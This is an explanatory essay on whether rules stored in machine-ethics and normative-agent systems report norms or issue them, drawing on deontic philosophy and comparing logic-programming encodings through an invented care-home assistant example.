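# Stored Rules as Facts about Norms in Machine Ethics and Normative Agents

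## Norms, statements about norms, and programs that reason with rules

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build programs whose choices respect ethical or legal rules. A normative agent is a program that takes such rules into account when it selects an action. Many of these systems store their rules in a database alongside ordinary facts, and decide by checking whether a rule is in the database or follows from what is there. Database entries are normally true or false, but many philosophers of law hold that orders and permissions are neither. A stored rule might therefore be an order to the program, or it might be a record that somebody gave an order.

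The same ambiguity turns up in ordinary speech. Suppose the manager of a care home tells a staff meeting, "Visitors may not see medical records", having just decided the matter. Her saying so puts the rule into effect. An hour later, a guide showing a family around the building says the same sentence. The guide is reporting the rule, with no power to forbid anything herself, and her report can be wrong. If the manager made an exception for close relatives, what the guide said is false. The staff might find the manager's rule harsh or doubt her authority to make it, but it would be odd for them to reply "that's false" to her announcement.

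The vocabulary for distinguishing the two comes from "Norms Language and Truth", a chapter of Georg Henrik von Wright's *Norm and Action* (1963). A norm-formulation is the sign or words used to state a norm, such as a traffic light or the manager's six words. The norm is what the manager lays down by saying those words. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin developed the distinction in their book *Normative Systems* (1971) and a 1973 paper. *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions* (Åqvist, 2008) sets out their definitions, in which a norm is a prescription that something ought to, may or must not be done. A norm-proposition, such as the one the guide expressed, is the proposition that a certain norm exists, and it is true or false depending on whether that norm exists.

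Wording alone never determines whether a speaker is issuing a norm or stating that one exists. In von Wright's example, a householder who says "You may park your car in front of my house" could be granting permission or reporting the parking regulations. (Von Wright credits the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius with first noting the pattern clearly, in 1941.) The difference lies in how the sentence is used, and sometimes one utterance has both uses. A senior nurse who tells a junior "You ought to wash your hands" may be both reminding him of a standing order and giving it again. Von Wright thought the distinction survived such mixtures, since two meanings can occur together and still differ. The difficulty is worse with a string of symbols in a computer's memory, which has no tone of voice and often no identifiable speaker.

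The claim that norms are neither true nor false is less clear for some kinds of norm than for the rule in the care-home case. Von Wright thought the claim safe for prescriptions, meaning commands, prohibitions and permissions that an authority gives to somebody. He was inclined to extend it to the rules of games, since a player who is mistaken in thinking that chess has a certain rule believes a false proposition about the rules, which is different from a rule being false. He took no position on moral principles in that book. The claim is therefore most secure for the care-home manager's rule, which is a prescription, and less secure for the databases of moral principles that some machine-ethics projects want. Someone who believes in moral truths can treat the entries in such a database as ordinary true-or-false statements without relying on von Wright's account.

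A norm-proposition also concerns a particular set of norms, even when the speaker doesn't mention it. A convenient word for such a set is "code", meaning the norms that some authority, group or person has issued or accepted. In Åqvist's version of the Alchourrón–Bulygin notation, each descriptive operator carries a letter for the authority and reads "it is obligatory according to x that", whereas the prescriptive operator reads only "it ought to be that". The guide's sentence can be true of this care home and false of the one across the street without the two guides contradicting each other.

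Von Wright originally placed a further item, the "normative statement", between norms and norm-propositions. This was a true-or-false statement that something ought to, may or must not be done, and the existence of a norm made it true. Bulygin, in *El papel de la verdad en el discurso normativo*, argues that a normative statement is a norm-proposition in short form. "You must not park here", when said to inform, is true in exactly the circumstances in which "There is a norm forbidding parking here" is true, and he cannot see how anyone could inform a driver of the regulations except by telling him that there is such a norm. He once also held that the two sentences mean the same, but withdrew that claim after criticism from the legal philosopher Pablo Navarro. Their equal truth conditions are enough for treating the two as one here. Bulygin points out that the longer form also has a practical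 advantage, because nobody can use it to issue a prohibition. An engineer who wanted a database entry to serve only as a report could store the longer form.

### Facts, if-then rules and failed proofs

The programs in question mostly belong to logic programming, a style in which the programmer writes down statements and the computer searches for proofs. There are facts, there are if-then rules for getting further statements out of the facts, and there are queries. Here is one of each, in the notation of the language Prolog:

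```
resident(maria).
at_home(X) :- resident(X), not signed_out(X).
?- at_home(maria).
```

The first line is the fact that Maria is a resident. The second is a rule. The sign in the middle means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for anyone, so the rule means "anyone is at home if they are a resident and have not signed out". The third line is a query to check whether Maria is at home.

To answer the query, the program looks for a derivation, a chain of steps from the stored lines to the queried statement. No stored fact matches the query, but the rule's conclusion does when Maria replaces X. The program must then establish the rule's two conditions. The first is a stored fact. The second is that Maria has not signed out, so the program tries to prove that she has. It finds no fact or rule that would yield this, and treats the failure as proof that she has not. Both conditions are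 now met, so the program answers yes.

That last step is called negation as failure. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described it as an extra inference rule for a theorem prover, which lets the program infer that a statement is false if every possible proof of it fails. The step is not valid in ordinary logic. Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, gives the example of a program that lists a library's books and names one as borrowed. Those lines do not imply that another book is on the shelf, because they contain only positive information. The program assumes the negative facts by default. Clark defended the step by arguing that the stored lines imply more than they state. If they are read as complete definitions, so that the people with a sign-out entry are the only people who have signed out, then the negative conclusions do follow.

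This relies on the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) contrasted with the open-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under the open-world assumption, the only answers to a query are those the database can prove. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple positive statement about named things counts as false if there is no proof of it. This works well for an airline timetable, because the airline lists every flight and a missing entry means that there is no such flight. It works less well for a sign-out book, because if Maria walked out through the garden without signing, the program still answers that she is at home. If someone later adds the line `signed_out(maria)`, the program no longer gives that answer, whereas in ordinary logic extra premises never remove a conclusion.

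Some languages also have a stronger negation, for cases where failing to prove something is not enough to treat it as false. One is answer set programming, a relative of Prolog. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reason about obligations. In this language, `not p` holds when the program fails to prove p, while `-p` holds only when some rule establishes that p is false. If the program has no information about p, `not p` is true and `-p` is not. Written with `-`, the rule above would need positive evidence that Maria has not signed out, such as an entry by a nurse who has just seen her. The same distinction applies to rules of conduct, where finding no prohibition of an act (weak permission) differs from finding a rule that permits it (strong permission).

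### Programs that act

A database only answers questions. A widespread design for programs that act is the BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human beings as planners. The three words come from everyday psychology, but in a program they name data structures. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes these structures and the cycle that connects them. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, which may be partial or wrong. Desires are the states of the world it aims at, and they may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit, and they must be consistent with one another. On each round, sensors deliver input, and a belief revision function updates the beliefs so that the new input does not clash with the old. An option-generation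 function then produces desires from the updated beliefs and the current intentions, and a filter keeps those that look achievable. These become intentions, and the program picks plans for them and carries out the actions. Programmers usually write the plans in advance. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) sets out the general plan format of the language AgentSpeak, in which a plan has a goal, a list of guard conditions and a sequence of actions. The program considers the plan only while it holds the goal, and adopts it only if the guards, which typically stand for beliefs, are satisfied. The details vary between languages. For example, the cycle in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) begins by dropping every goal that the beliefs show to be achieved, and only then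 picks an event and looks for a plan that fits it.

Machine ethics and the study of normative agents try to build rules into this machinery. One reason is that nobody can give an agent a command for every situation, and *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) contrasts direct commands with guidelines for how an agent should deal with its surroundings. Its example is Andy, a retail agent with a list of norms to follow, including an obligation to share information about a joint project with a partner company. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) describe an architecture that keeps the rules in a separate module. A planner proposes an action, and before the system acts, an "ethical reasoner" checks the proposal against stored ethical and legal theories.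 It returns a verdict on whether the action is acceptable, with an explanation. The planner can be a neural network, because the check does not depend on how the proposal was produced. One of their illustrations is a smart home that settles moral dilemmas by weighing the norms of its various stakeholders. Those norms are supplied from outside the system, already formulated.

### Three rules for a care home

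A small invented case will serve from here on. A care home has an assistant, a program with a voice and a screen in the corridor, which can answer questions and page the staff. The manager has issued three rules for it:

1. Telling a visitor a resident's diagnosis is forbidden.
2. Telling a resident's doctor the resident's medication is permitted.
3. If a resident falls, alerting a nurse is obligatory.

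A programmer types the rules into the assistant's rule base, the part of its memory that holds norms. A visitor later asks what is wrong with the man in room 4. Before answering, the assistant runs a query to check whether telling this person the diagnosis is forbidden. The first rule and the stored fact that the person asking is a visitor together imply that it is, so the assistant declines to answer.

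The entry that produced this yes can be read prescriptively or descriptively. On the prescriptive reading, it is a norm addressed to the assistant, the manager's "don't" in another notation. On the descriptive reading, it is a norm-proposition, namely that the manager's code prohibits telling visitors a diagnosis. The yes is then a statement about a norm, like the guide's remark to the family, and it can be false, for instance if the programmer misheard the manager. The visitor gets the same refusal in either case, so watching the assistant work will not show which reading is right.

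The descriptive reading is implicit in such systems because their designers seldom state which of the two they intend, while the formalisms they choose tend to treat norms as true or false. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) has the system designer specify conditional norms directly. Each becomes an atom, a basic formula that a given description of the situation makes either true or false. If the atom for "alerting a nurse is obligatory, given a fall" is true and there has been a fall, then "alerting a nurse is obligatory" is also true. Agents can also have beliefs about norms, including mistaken ones. These features fit norm-propositions, but the logic is meant for choosing the action with the least serious total of norm violations, and for that purpose the same formulas function as demands on the agent. *What if Pinocchio Were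 a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) similarly defines a conditional norm as active when the program can infer its condition from its database.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, come closer to saying how they interpret stored rules. Their dialogue agent, SocialBot, must respect the wishes of a user, Karli, such as "Do not share my medical records". It stores her rules in her own partition of its knowledge base and treats them as true within that partition. It infers Karli's beliefs from them, for example that sharing her prescriptions with her mother is impermissible. Olson and colleagues stress that this inference is an estimate, since she may be happy for her mother to know and not have mentioned it. This is in effect the descriptive reading, though they do not call it that. The agent carries out a plan only if it estimates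 that Karli considers the act permissible, so a conclusion about what she thinks governs what the program does.

Other designers avoid the question by not storing such statements. Gupta and colleagues quote the logician David Makinson's remark that it makes no sense to call norms true or false, so they turn norms into constraints. An obligation to bring about p becomes an instruction to reject any candidate description of the world in which p does not hold. This instruction limits which answers the program can reach, but it is not a statement the program can prove. The descriptive reading therefore applies only where the program can look up or derive a norm or a verdict such as "forbidden".

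The care-home assistant gives the visitor the same refusal either way, but the difference matters to whoever runs it when the situation is less clear-cut.

A new case arises when a visitor asks the assistant about a resident's medication. The diagnosis rule covers visitors but not medication, and the medication rule covers doctors but not visitors, so queries for a prohibition and a permission both fail. If the rule base is a complete record of the manager's code, the programmer can conclude that the code doesn't cover this case. Somebody still has to decide whether the assistant may answer the visitor.

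The same edit to a stored rule can either correct an error or record a change in the norm. Suppose the entry for the diagnosis rule reads "permitted" on Monday and "forbidden" on Tuesday. If the programmer corrected a typing error, the prohibition was in force all along and Monday's entry was false. If the manager changed her mind overnight, each entry was true on its day. Dates can complicate this further because, as Bulygin observes of legal systems, a norm can belong to a system before it applies to anyone, and a repealed norm can still apply to some cases.

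The rule base can also hold rules that do not govern the assistant. The assistant might store the visiting rules of the hospital next door so that it can tell families what to expect there, and a query about those rules would return a yes or no in the same form. Only the manager's rules should affect what the assistant itself does. An agent can believe that a norm exists without intending to follow it. Forming a goal from that belief is a separate step, which researchers on normative agents call norm adoption, and querying the rule base does not perform it.

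## How norms are written into a knowledge base and queried

The care-home assistant could keep the manager's rules without storing any of them. For the rule about diagnoses, one plan in the style of AgentSpeak would be enough:

```
+asks(V, diagnosis(R)) : visitor(V) <- say(V, "Please speak to a nurse").
```

The plan starts when somebody, V, asks for the diagnosis of a resident, R. Its guard checks that V is a visitor, and its only action is a polite refusal. Visitors don't learn the diagnosis, as the manager wanted, but the norm is hard-wired, meaning that no line of the program states the prohibition. If an inspector asks the assistant what the home's rule on diagnoses is, the assistant has no entry to look up.

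*Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000) gives two reasons for storing norms explicitly instead of hard-wiring them. Circumstances change, which can make a norm obsolete or require a modified one, and agents meet agents from other systems that follow different norms. The first reason is weaker, since a programmer can edit a plan just as they can edit a rule, and the paper itself assumes that norms stay fixed. The second is harder to dismiss, because an agent follows any rule that is hard-wired into it, and the assistant should not follow the hospital's visiting rules.

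Dignum and colleagues also rejected a filter that removes every goal that conflicts with a norm, because an agent with such a filter would always obey. In their example, the staff of a university department have a norm of attending the weekly seminar, but today one of them is obliged to make a telephone call that conflicts with it. A program can resolve this conflict only if both demands are in a form it can compare. Dignum and colleagues therefore treat norms as "a form of beliefs", since an agent's understanding of the norms can be incomplete or wrong.

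Designers have since written explicit norms in several formats. The format affects what a program can determine about its own rules and how it handles violations.

### Norm records

One option is a record with fields, like a row in a table. Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) used records with a type, a content, an activation condition and an expiry condition. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, have seven fields. The rule about falls would look like this in their format:

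```
norm r3
  type:        obligation
  content:     alert_nurse(R)
  target:      assistant
  activation:  fallen(R)
  expiry:      attended(R)
  sanction:    none
  reward:      none
```

The rule's target is a role, so the rule would also apply to a replacement assistant. The manager never said when the duty ends, but the format has a field for it, so the programmer has to decide. Here the duty ends once somebody is with the resident.

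This record is general and binds nobody until a resident falls. When Maria falls, the program creates an instance of the record, replacing R with Maria and the role with the assistant itself. Every variable in the other fields must also occur in the activation condition, because matching that condition supplies the names. Criado and colleagues keep records and instances in separate stores. A query to the norm store checks whether the home has a rule about falls, and it returns yes even when nobody has fallen. A query to the instance store checks whether the assistant has to alert a nurse about Maria now, and it returns yes only from her fall until somebody reaches her.

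A violation consists of several entries. The instance requires the assistant to tell a nurse about Maria, and the log shows that the assistant sent nothing. These entries don't contradict each other, so the program can keep reasoning and look up the sanction. But if a nurse hears the fall and arrives within ten seconds, before the assistant has done anything, the instance expires without its content being carried out. Because none of the seven fields is a deadline, they don't settle whether the assistant broke the rule or had no time to follow it.

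The manager's second rule, which permits telling a doctor the medication, has no record because the type field allows only obligations and prohibitions. Everything else counts as permitted by default, so a query about telling the doctor would return "permitted" for the same reason as a query about watering the plants.

None of the fields records who issued the norm either. The architecture of Criado and colleagues keeps something close to this in a separate entry, `opinion(norm, expert, salience)`. Their agent learns its norms from messages sent by experts, who also rate each norm's importance from 0 to 1. An expert reports an importance of zero to tell the agent that a norm has been abolished. In their example, a firefighter must abort a rescue that has become too risky. Three experts, who might be his instructor, his boss at the station and the leader of his brigade, rate this norm at 0.75,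 0.2 and 0.8. The program gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, so it arrives at 0.64 rather than the plain average of 0.58. The entry identifies who told the agent about a norm, but an instructor who passes on the regulations did not make them, just as the guide at the care home did not make the rule about medical records.

The way a program uses its stored norms can undo some of the advantages of storing them. Meneguzzi and Luck's agent responds to a new prohibition by suppressing every plan that contains the forbidden action. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* that this leaves the agent no way to break a norm on purpose. This is close to hard-wiring the norms, except that the program changes which plans are available whenever it receives a new one.

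Winikoff and colleagues begin with a record too. Theirs has five fields, for the people concerned, the word "must" or "must not", the aim, the condition and the penalty. Their example is the rule that passengers on public transport must have a ticket or pay a fine. The programmer then turns each record into a goal with three plans. For the rule about falls, and leaving out some detail, the result would be:

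```
+!r3(R) : on_duty & best(r3, ignore) <- true.
+!r3(R) : on_duty & best(r3, comply) <- alert_nurse(R).
+!r3(R) : not on_duty                <- true.
```

The body `true` means "do nothing", so the program can choose to violate the norm, and it does so if it prefers the consequences of ignoring the rule to those of its other options. However, the running program no longer contains the norm. It can look up which plans exist for `r3` and what each would bring about, but the programmer used the word "must" only to decide which pattern of plans to write. The paper lists adding norms while the agent runs as future work. Frank Dignum co-wrote both this paper and the one from 2000, which gave changing circumstances as a reason for storing norms explicitly.

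### Obligations in the belief base

Another option is to put a BDI agent's current duties among its beliefs, where they can trigger plans. Dignum and colleagues outlined this approach. When the condition of a norm becomes true, their interpreter adds a "deontic event" to the list of events the agent has to respond to, and the programmer writes plans for such events. These plans need not comply with the norm; they mention an unscrupulous agent that responds to a burdensome obligation by leaving the country.

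Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, have a working version. They extended a language for writing norms, NPL, with sanctions, and called the result NPL(s). In it the rule about falls could read:

```
norm r3: fallen(R)
   -> obligation(assistant, not attended(R), alerted(R), '30 seconds')
   if unfulfilled: late(R).

sanction-rule late(R) -> sanction(assistant, log_lapse(R)).
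```

The obligation has four parts: the agent who owes it, a condition that must remain true for it to stay in force, the state that the agent must bring about, and a deadline. When Maria falls, an engine inside the agent creates an obligation in the state "active" and writes it into the belief base. If the alert goes out within thirty seconds, the obligation becomes "fulfilled"; otherwise, it becomes "unfulfilled". If a nurse reaches Maria before either of these happens, the condition `not attended(R)` becomes false and the obligation becomes "inactive". Separating the deadline from the reason for dropping the obligation settles the case that the seven-field record left unclear.

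The new belief then triggers a plan, which the programmer has written for it:

```
+obligation(assistant, _, alerted(R), _)
   <- .send(nurse, tell, fallen(R)); +alerted(R).
```

The underscores stand for parts that the plan ignores. Without this plan the belief would have no effect. Yan and colleagues say that their engine only computes entries and that something else has to read them and act. In their case study, a simulated yoghurt plant, one agent is responsible for filling bottles and another controls a valve. If a bottle comes out wrong and the valve's recent performance has been poor, the engine writes a sanction against the valve agent into the filling agent's beliefs. That entry triggers a plan in which the filling agent sends the valve agent a message to correct its estimate of the flow.

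The program can record a violation as a state, and the violation can trigger a further norm. In one small example, Alice has three seconds to bring something about. When she fails, the engine produces a fine, which obliges Bob to collect it within two seconds. If Bob also fails, the engine produces a sanction that removes him from the system.

A query to the belief base finds only the duties the assistant has at the moment. If nobody has fallen, the assistant has none, so the query finds nothing about falls even though the manager's rule is in force. The general rule is in a separate file of norms that the engine reads when it starts. The assistant would have to consult that file to explain the home's rules to a family.

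The obligation names the agent who owes it but not the person who imposed it. Dignum and colleagues use a richer notation, which labels each obligation with the agent who owes it, the individual it is owed to, and the society or organisation that enforces it. The rule about falls would become something like "in this care home, the assistant owes it to Maria that a nurse hears of her fall". With these labels, an agent can owe an outcome to Bill and its opposite to Chris without contradiction, but it cannot owe both to Bill.

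### Verdicts as conclusions

Much of machine ethics uses general if-then rules whose conclusions are verdicts such as "unjust" or "impermissible". Most of these systems are answer set programs. The solver for such a program returns answer sets, which are collections of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing the rules do not support. A program can have several answer sets, each describing one way the world could be.

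*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) applies this to Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant's dispute over whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. In Ganascia's program for Aristotelian ethics, a person performs an action if it achieves the goal and the program fails to prove that it is unjust. An action is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of an alternative. Ganascia first lists lying and murder as bad without ranking one against the other. You then tell the truth in half of the answer sets and lie in the other half. Adding a line that ranks murder as worse than lying removes every answer set in which you tell the truth.

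The answer to a query such as `?- unjust(A)` depends on these rankings, which Ganascia says vary with culture, social environment and personal commitment. The predicate `unjust` takes the action as an argument, but not the culture or person whose ranking was used, so if one program held two people's verdicts, nothing would show whose was whose.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, add the missing place. They write `imp(conduct, A)` for "action A is impermissible according to the code of conduct" and `per(conduct, A)` for "permissible". Their sample code prohibits killing, and its rule makes an action impermissible if somebody's death is among its consequences. The manager's rule about diagnoses, in a slightly simplified version of their notation, would be:

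```
imp(manager, A) :- act(A), causes(A, learns(V, diagnosis(R))), visitor(V).
per(manager, A) :- act(A), not imp(manager, A).

?- imp(manager, read_chart_aloud).
```

The query checks whether the manager's code, together with the stored facts, makes reading a chart aloud impermissible. It succeeds if a visitor is within earshot and would learn a diagnosis. This is a little broader than what the manager said, which was only about telling. The program works out the verdict from what the act causes, so no one had to list reading aloud as forbidden. The second line makes an act permissible if the program cannot show that it is impermissible, so the manager's explicit permission for doctors is again not stored as a separate entry.

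To record a violation, the programmer needs the fact that the act took place and one more rule:

```
done(read_chart_aloud).
breach(X, A) :- imp(X, A), done(A).
```

The statements `imp(manager, read_chart_aloud)` and `done(read_chart_aloud)` are both true in the same answer set, so the program derives a breach of the manager's code and continues running.

The first argument of `imp` lets a program hold conflicting verdicts from different ethical theories, as Berreby and colleagues' main example shows. A doctor can give a hundred patients one of three experimental treatments. The treatment called Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, and 30 of those it cures survive only because they receive organs from the people who died. In the version where the good lies in being helpful, act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, while the code against killing rules out all three treatments. The program holds both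 `per(actUti, give(gamma))` and `imp(conduct, give(gamma))`. Without the first argument, the verdict from the code against killing would prevent any theory from permitting Gamma, because the permission rule applies only when the program can't derive a verdict of impermissibility. The argument has the same function as the letter for the authority in Åqvist's notation, though here it names an ethical theory more often than a person.

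### A supervisor beside the agent

All the encodings above assume that somebody writes the agent's plans or its rules for action. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, by trying actions and collecting rewards. The policy has no obvious place for a norm, so Neufeld and colleagues put the norms in a second program, a supervisor. The supervisor translates the current state into facts and queries a deontic reasoner, a prover for statements about obligation and prohibition, to find which available actions comply with the norms.

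*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes how Neufeld's design incorporates norms into learning. Each state the agent visits has a set of labels. Constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, connect these labels to the terms used in the rules. The supervisor can then determine whether the agent has violated a rule. It reports the result to the agent, which adjusts its policy to put compliance before reward.

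Suppose the assistant's answers come from a learned policy. The supervisor's material for the diagnosis rule might look like this:

```
labels:     visitor_present, about(omar), says(diabetes)
counts as:  visitor_present, about(R), says(D), has(R, D)  =>  tells_diagnosis
norm:       forbidden(tells_diagnosis)
```

Omar is the man in room 4. Before the assistant speaks, the supervisor can run the query on each candidate answer and pass on only those that do not amount to telling the diagnosis. If the assistant has already spoken, the same derivation shows a violation, which the supervisor reports as feedback for learning. Neither case produces a contradiction, because the prohibition is in the reasoner and the act is in the labels.

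Dividing the work this way has two limits. The reasoner receives only the labels, so if the camera misses a visitor by the door, the reasoner will classify every answer as compliant. The part that acts has only a policy shaped by repeated feedback, not the rule itself, so a question about why it refuses visitors would have to go to the supervisor.

A supervisor can also store more than one party's norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* builds on Jiminy, an architecture that uses arguments from several stakeholders, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, to work out what an agent may do. Jiminy's input includes the source of each argument, whereas the line `forbidden(tells_diagnosis)` above would need an extra parameter to show that the norm came from the manager.

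Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds a related reasoning unit into the agent. In the paper's example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may get in its way, and others may have fallen into the river. The unit contains default rules, which allow exceptions. One leads from "somebody is in the water" to an obligation to rescue them, and another leads from "somebody is on the bridge" to an obligation not to push them off. The unit also stores an order of priority for when the robot cannot do both. Other components carry out what the unit derives. One can block actions that would push a person off, and another is a network trained to perform rescues. A query to this unit returns obligations, as a query to the belief base does in the work of Yan and colleagues. A moral judge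 can add rules when the robot overlooks something, but the rules are not labeled with the judge who supplied them.

### Norms as constraints

The remaining encoding leaves out the verdict. Gupta and colleagues turn norms into constraints on answer sets, and would write the rule about falls as the last line of the following program. For comparison, the middle line states the same rule as a conclusion.

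```
fallen(maria).

obligatory(manager, alert(R)) :- fallen(R).    % a rule with a conclusion

:- fallen(R), not alerted(R).                  % a constraint
```

The query `?- obligatory(manager, alert(maria)).` matches the rule's conclusion and gets the answer yes. The constraint has nothing to the left of `:-`, so a query has no conclusion to match. The constraint only makes the solver reject any answer set in which somebody has fallen and there has been no alert.

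Gupta and colleagues regard this as an advantage. If an obligation were an ordinary rule with `alerted(R)` as its conclusion, the program would infer from the fall that the alert had gone out, merely because it was required. A constraint only checks whether the alert took place, which other parts of the program must establish.

An indirect query of the constraint cannot distinguish a duty to raise the alarm from an alarm that has already been raised. Such a query allows the solver to generate answer sets with or without the alert, then checks whether `alerted(maria)` is true in every answer set that satisfies the constraint. It is, but it would also be true in every answer set if the programmer had deleted the constraint and entered `alerted(maria)` as a fact.

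Attributing the constraint to somebody fails for a similar reason. Suppose the hospital next door forbids its own assistants to page nurses about falls, and the programmer wants to store both institutions' rules. As conclusions they fit together:

```
obligatory(manager, alert(R)) :- fallen(R).
forbidden(hospital, alert(R)) :- fallen(R).
```

As constraints they do not:

```
:- fallen(R), not alerted(R).
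:- fallen(R), alerted(R).
```

Once Maria falls, the program has no answer sets, because every candidate either contains the alert or lacks it, and one of the two lines rejects it in each case. The programmer could add `manager` to the conditions of one line and `hospital` to those of the other, but these conditions would only turn the constraints on and off. With both on, the program again has no answer sets. Berreby and colleagues make a related complaint about an earlier program by Pereira and colleagues, which contains the line `falsum ← intentionalKilling`. They object mainly that the programmer has to state, act by act, which ones amount to intentional killing. They add that such programs cannot compare ethical theories.

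A plain violation has the same effect as the clash between the two institutions. If Maria has fallen and the assistant has raised no alarm, the solver finds no answer set, and the program cannot even confirm that Maria is a resident. Gupta and colleagues know that people break rules, so they provide a way to lift a constraint:

```
lapse(R) :- fallen(R), not alerted(R), not lapse(R).
lapse(R) :- fallen(R), pager_broken.
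```

The first line acts as a constraint. If its first two conditions hold and nothing else proves `lapse(R)`, the line would make `lapse(R)` true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible, so the solver rejects the answer set. If the pager is broken, the second line proves `lapse(R)` independently and the constraint no longer applies. In their example, a man must return a borrowed car by noon but brings it back at two o'clock because he was ill, and the program returns an answer set containing `fail_to_return_by_noon`.

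This technique gives the constraint a name that a query can use, but the query only finds whether one of the listed excuses applies. When the pager works and the assistant does its duty, `lapse(maria)` is false, and nothing else in the program refers to the duty. If the assistant ignores the fall for a reason the programmer didn't foresee, the program still has no answer set. In some of Gupta and colleagues' examples, the violation itself lifts the constraint. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, but recording that he does not go is enough to drop the obligation. The program stays consistent and correctly applies a further rule, that if he isn't going he should not tell them he is coming. But the answer set records only that he stayed at home and said nothing, not that he broke a duty.

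Permissions are even stranger in this encoding. Gupta and colleagues translate "p is permitted" as a constraint against any answer set in which p is definitely false. If the manager's permission to tell a doctor the medication were encoded this way, and the log established that the assistant had not told the doctor, the program would have no answer set, because not using a permission would count as a contradiction.

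Kowalski and Satoh (2018) treat obligations as goals that a program tries to satisfy. Their method, as Gupta and colleagues summarise it, ranks possible worlds by preference and selects the best. After a fall, the assistant would have the goal of making sure a nurse is told, and a world in which no nurse is told would rank lower. This handles violations better than an absolute constraint does, because a world that ranks lower is still possible. But such a goal is something for the program to achieve and, like a constraint, is not a statement about the manager's code.

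One advantage of constraints over stored verdicts is that they restrict the result on their own. The entry `obligatory(manager, alert(maria))` has no effect until a plan or another rule uses it. A programmer can combine the two by keeping the rule with its conclusion and adding `:- obligatory(manager, alert(R)), not alerted(R).` The manager's rule can then still be queried, with its source attached, and the added constraint makes the manager's rules about alerts binding on the program. The hospital's rule can be stored in the same rule base without such a constraint.

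| Encoding | Can a query find the rule? | Can an agent break it without contradiction? | Does it name its source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm record (Criado and colleagues) | Yes, both the general norm and its current instances | Yes | Only who reported it, in a separate entry |
| Record turned into plans (Winikoff and colleagues) | Only the plans made from it | Yes, one of the plans is to violate it | No |
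| Obligation in the belief base (Yan and colleagues) | Current duties, yes; the general rule is in a separate file | Yes, its state becomes "unfulfilled" | No, only who owes it |
| Verdict as a conclusion (Ganascia; Berreby and colleagues) | Yes, through the verdicts it yields | Yes, if the program records acts separately | Berreby and colleagues, yes; Ganascia, no |
| Separate supervisor (Neufeld and colleagues) | Yes, in the supervisor but not in the learned policy | Yes, the supervisor reports a violation | Only if the designer adds a label |
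| Constraint (Gupta and colleagues) | No | Only where the programmer has written an exception | No |

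## Does the answer to a query state a norm or report one?

When a visitor asks about Omar, the man in room 4, the assistant's query returns yes: telling her his diagnosis is forbidden. The argument that this yes reports a prohibition and does not issue one has three premises:

1. The program answers a query yes or no according to what is in the rule base or follows from it.
2. A statement that is true because of what a code contains is a norm-proposition.
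3. Nothing else in the engine turns the answer into a prescription.

If all three hold, everything the engine outputs about norms is a report. "Engine" here means the rule base and the procedure that searches it for proofs, not the parts of the assistant that speak or page the staff.

Premise 1 describes how a logic program works. If the manager drops the rule and nobody edits the file, the answer is still yes. Premise 2 is close to a definition, and *A Lewisian taxonomy for deontic logic* observes that people commonly take sentences about what a valid normative system forbids to be true or false. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, describe this as the mainstream way to reconcile deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with the view that norms are neither true nor false. Premise 3 relies on the idea that a norm needs somebody to make it. Guastini (2018),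 in *Two conceptions of norms*, writes that modern legal thinking widely accepts that a legal norm exists only if a sovereign or a delegated authority created it. A search procedure is not normally a sovereign or a delegated authority.

The first two premises leave a small gap, because one is about a rule base and the other is about a code. If the programmer typed "forbidden" where the manager had said "permitted", the answer "yes" matches the file but misstates the manager's code. The argument works only if the answer is about that code, which is what a family or an inspector wants to know. It therefore assumes that somebody keeps the rule base as a record of the code.

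### Inference between orders

The descriptive reading is attractive mainly because it makes the program's inferences easy to explain. A conclusion is usually said to follow from some premises if it cannot be false while they are true. Orders are neither true nor false, so by this definition nothing follows from an order. But some inferences between orders seem good. Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, quotes a late-1930s example from the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen: "Love your neighbor as yourself! Love yourself! (Therefore:) Love your neighbor!" Alf Ross named the problem Jørgensen's dilemma.

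The assistant makes the same kind of inference about Omar's visitor. If the stored rule is an order, it's unclear what justifies the program's conclusion. People who model such systems face this dilemma. For example, *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) adopts the view that a norm should not have a truth value.

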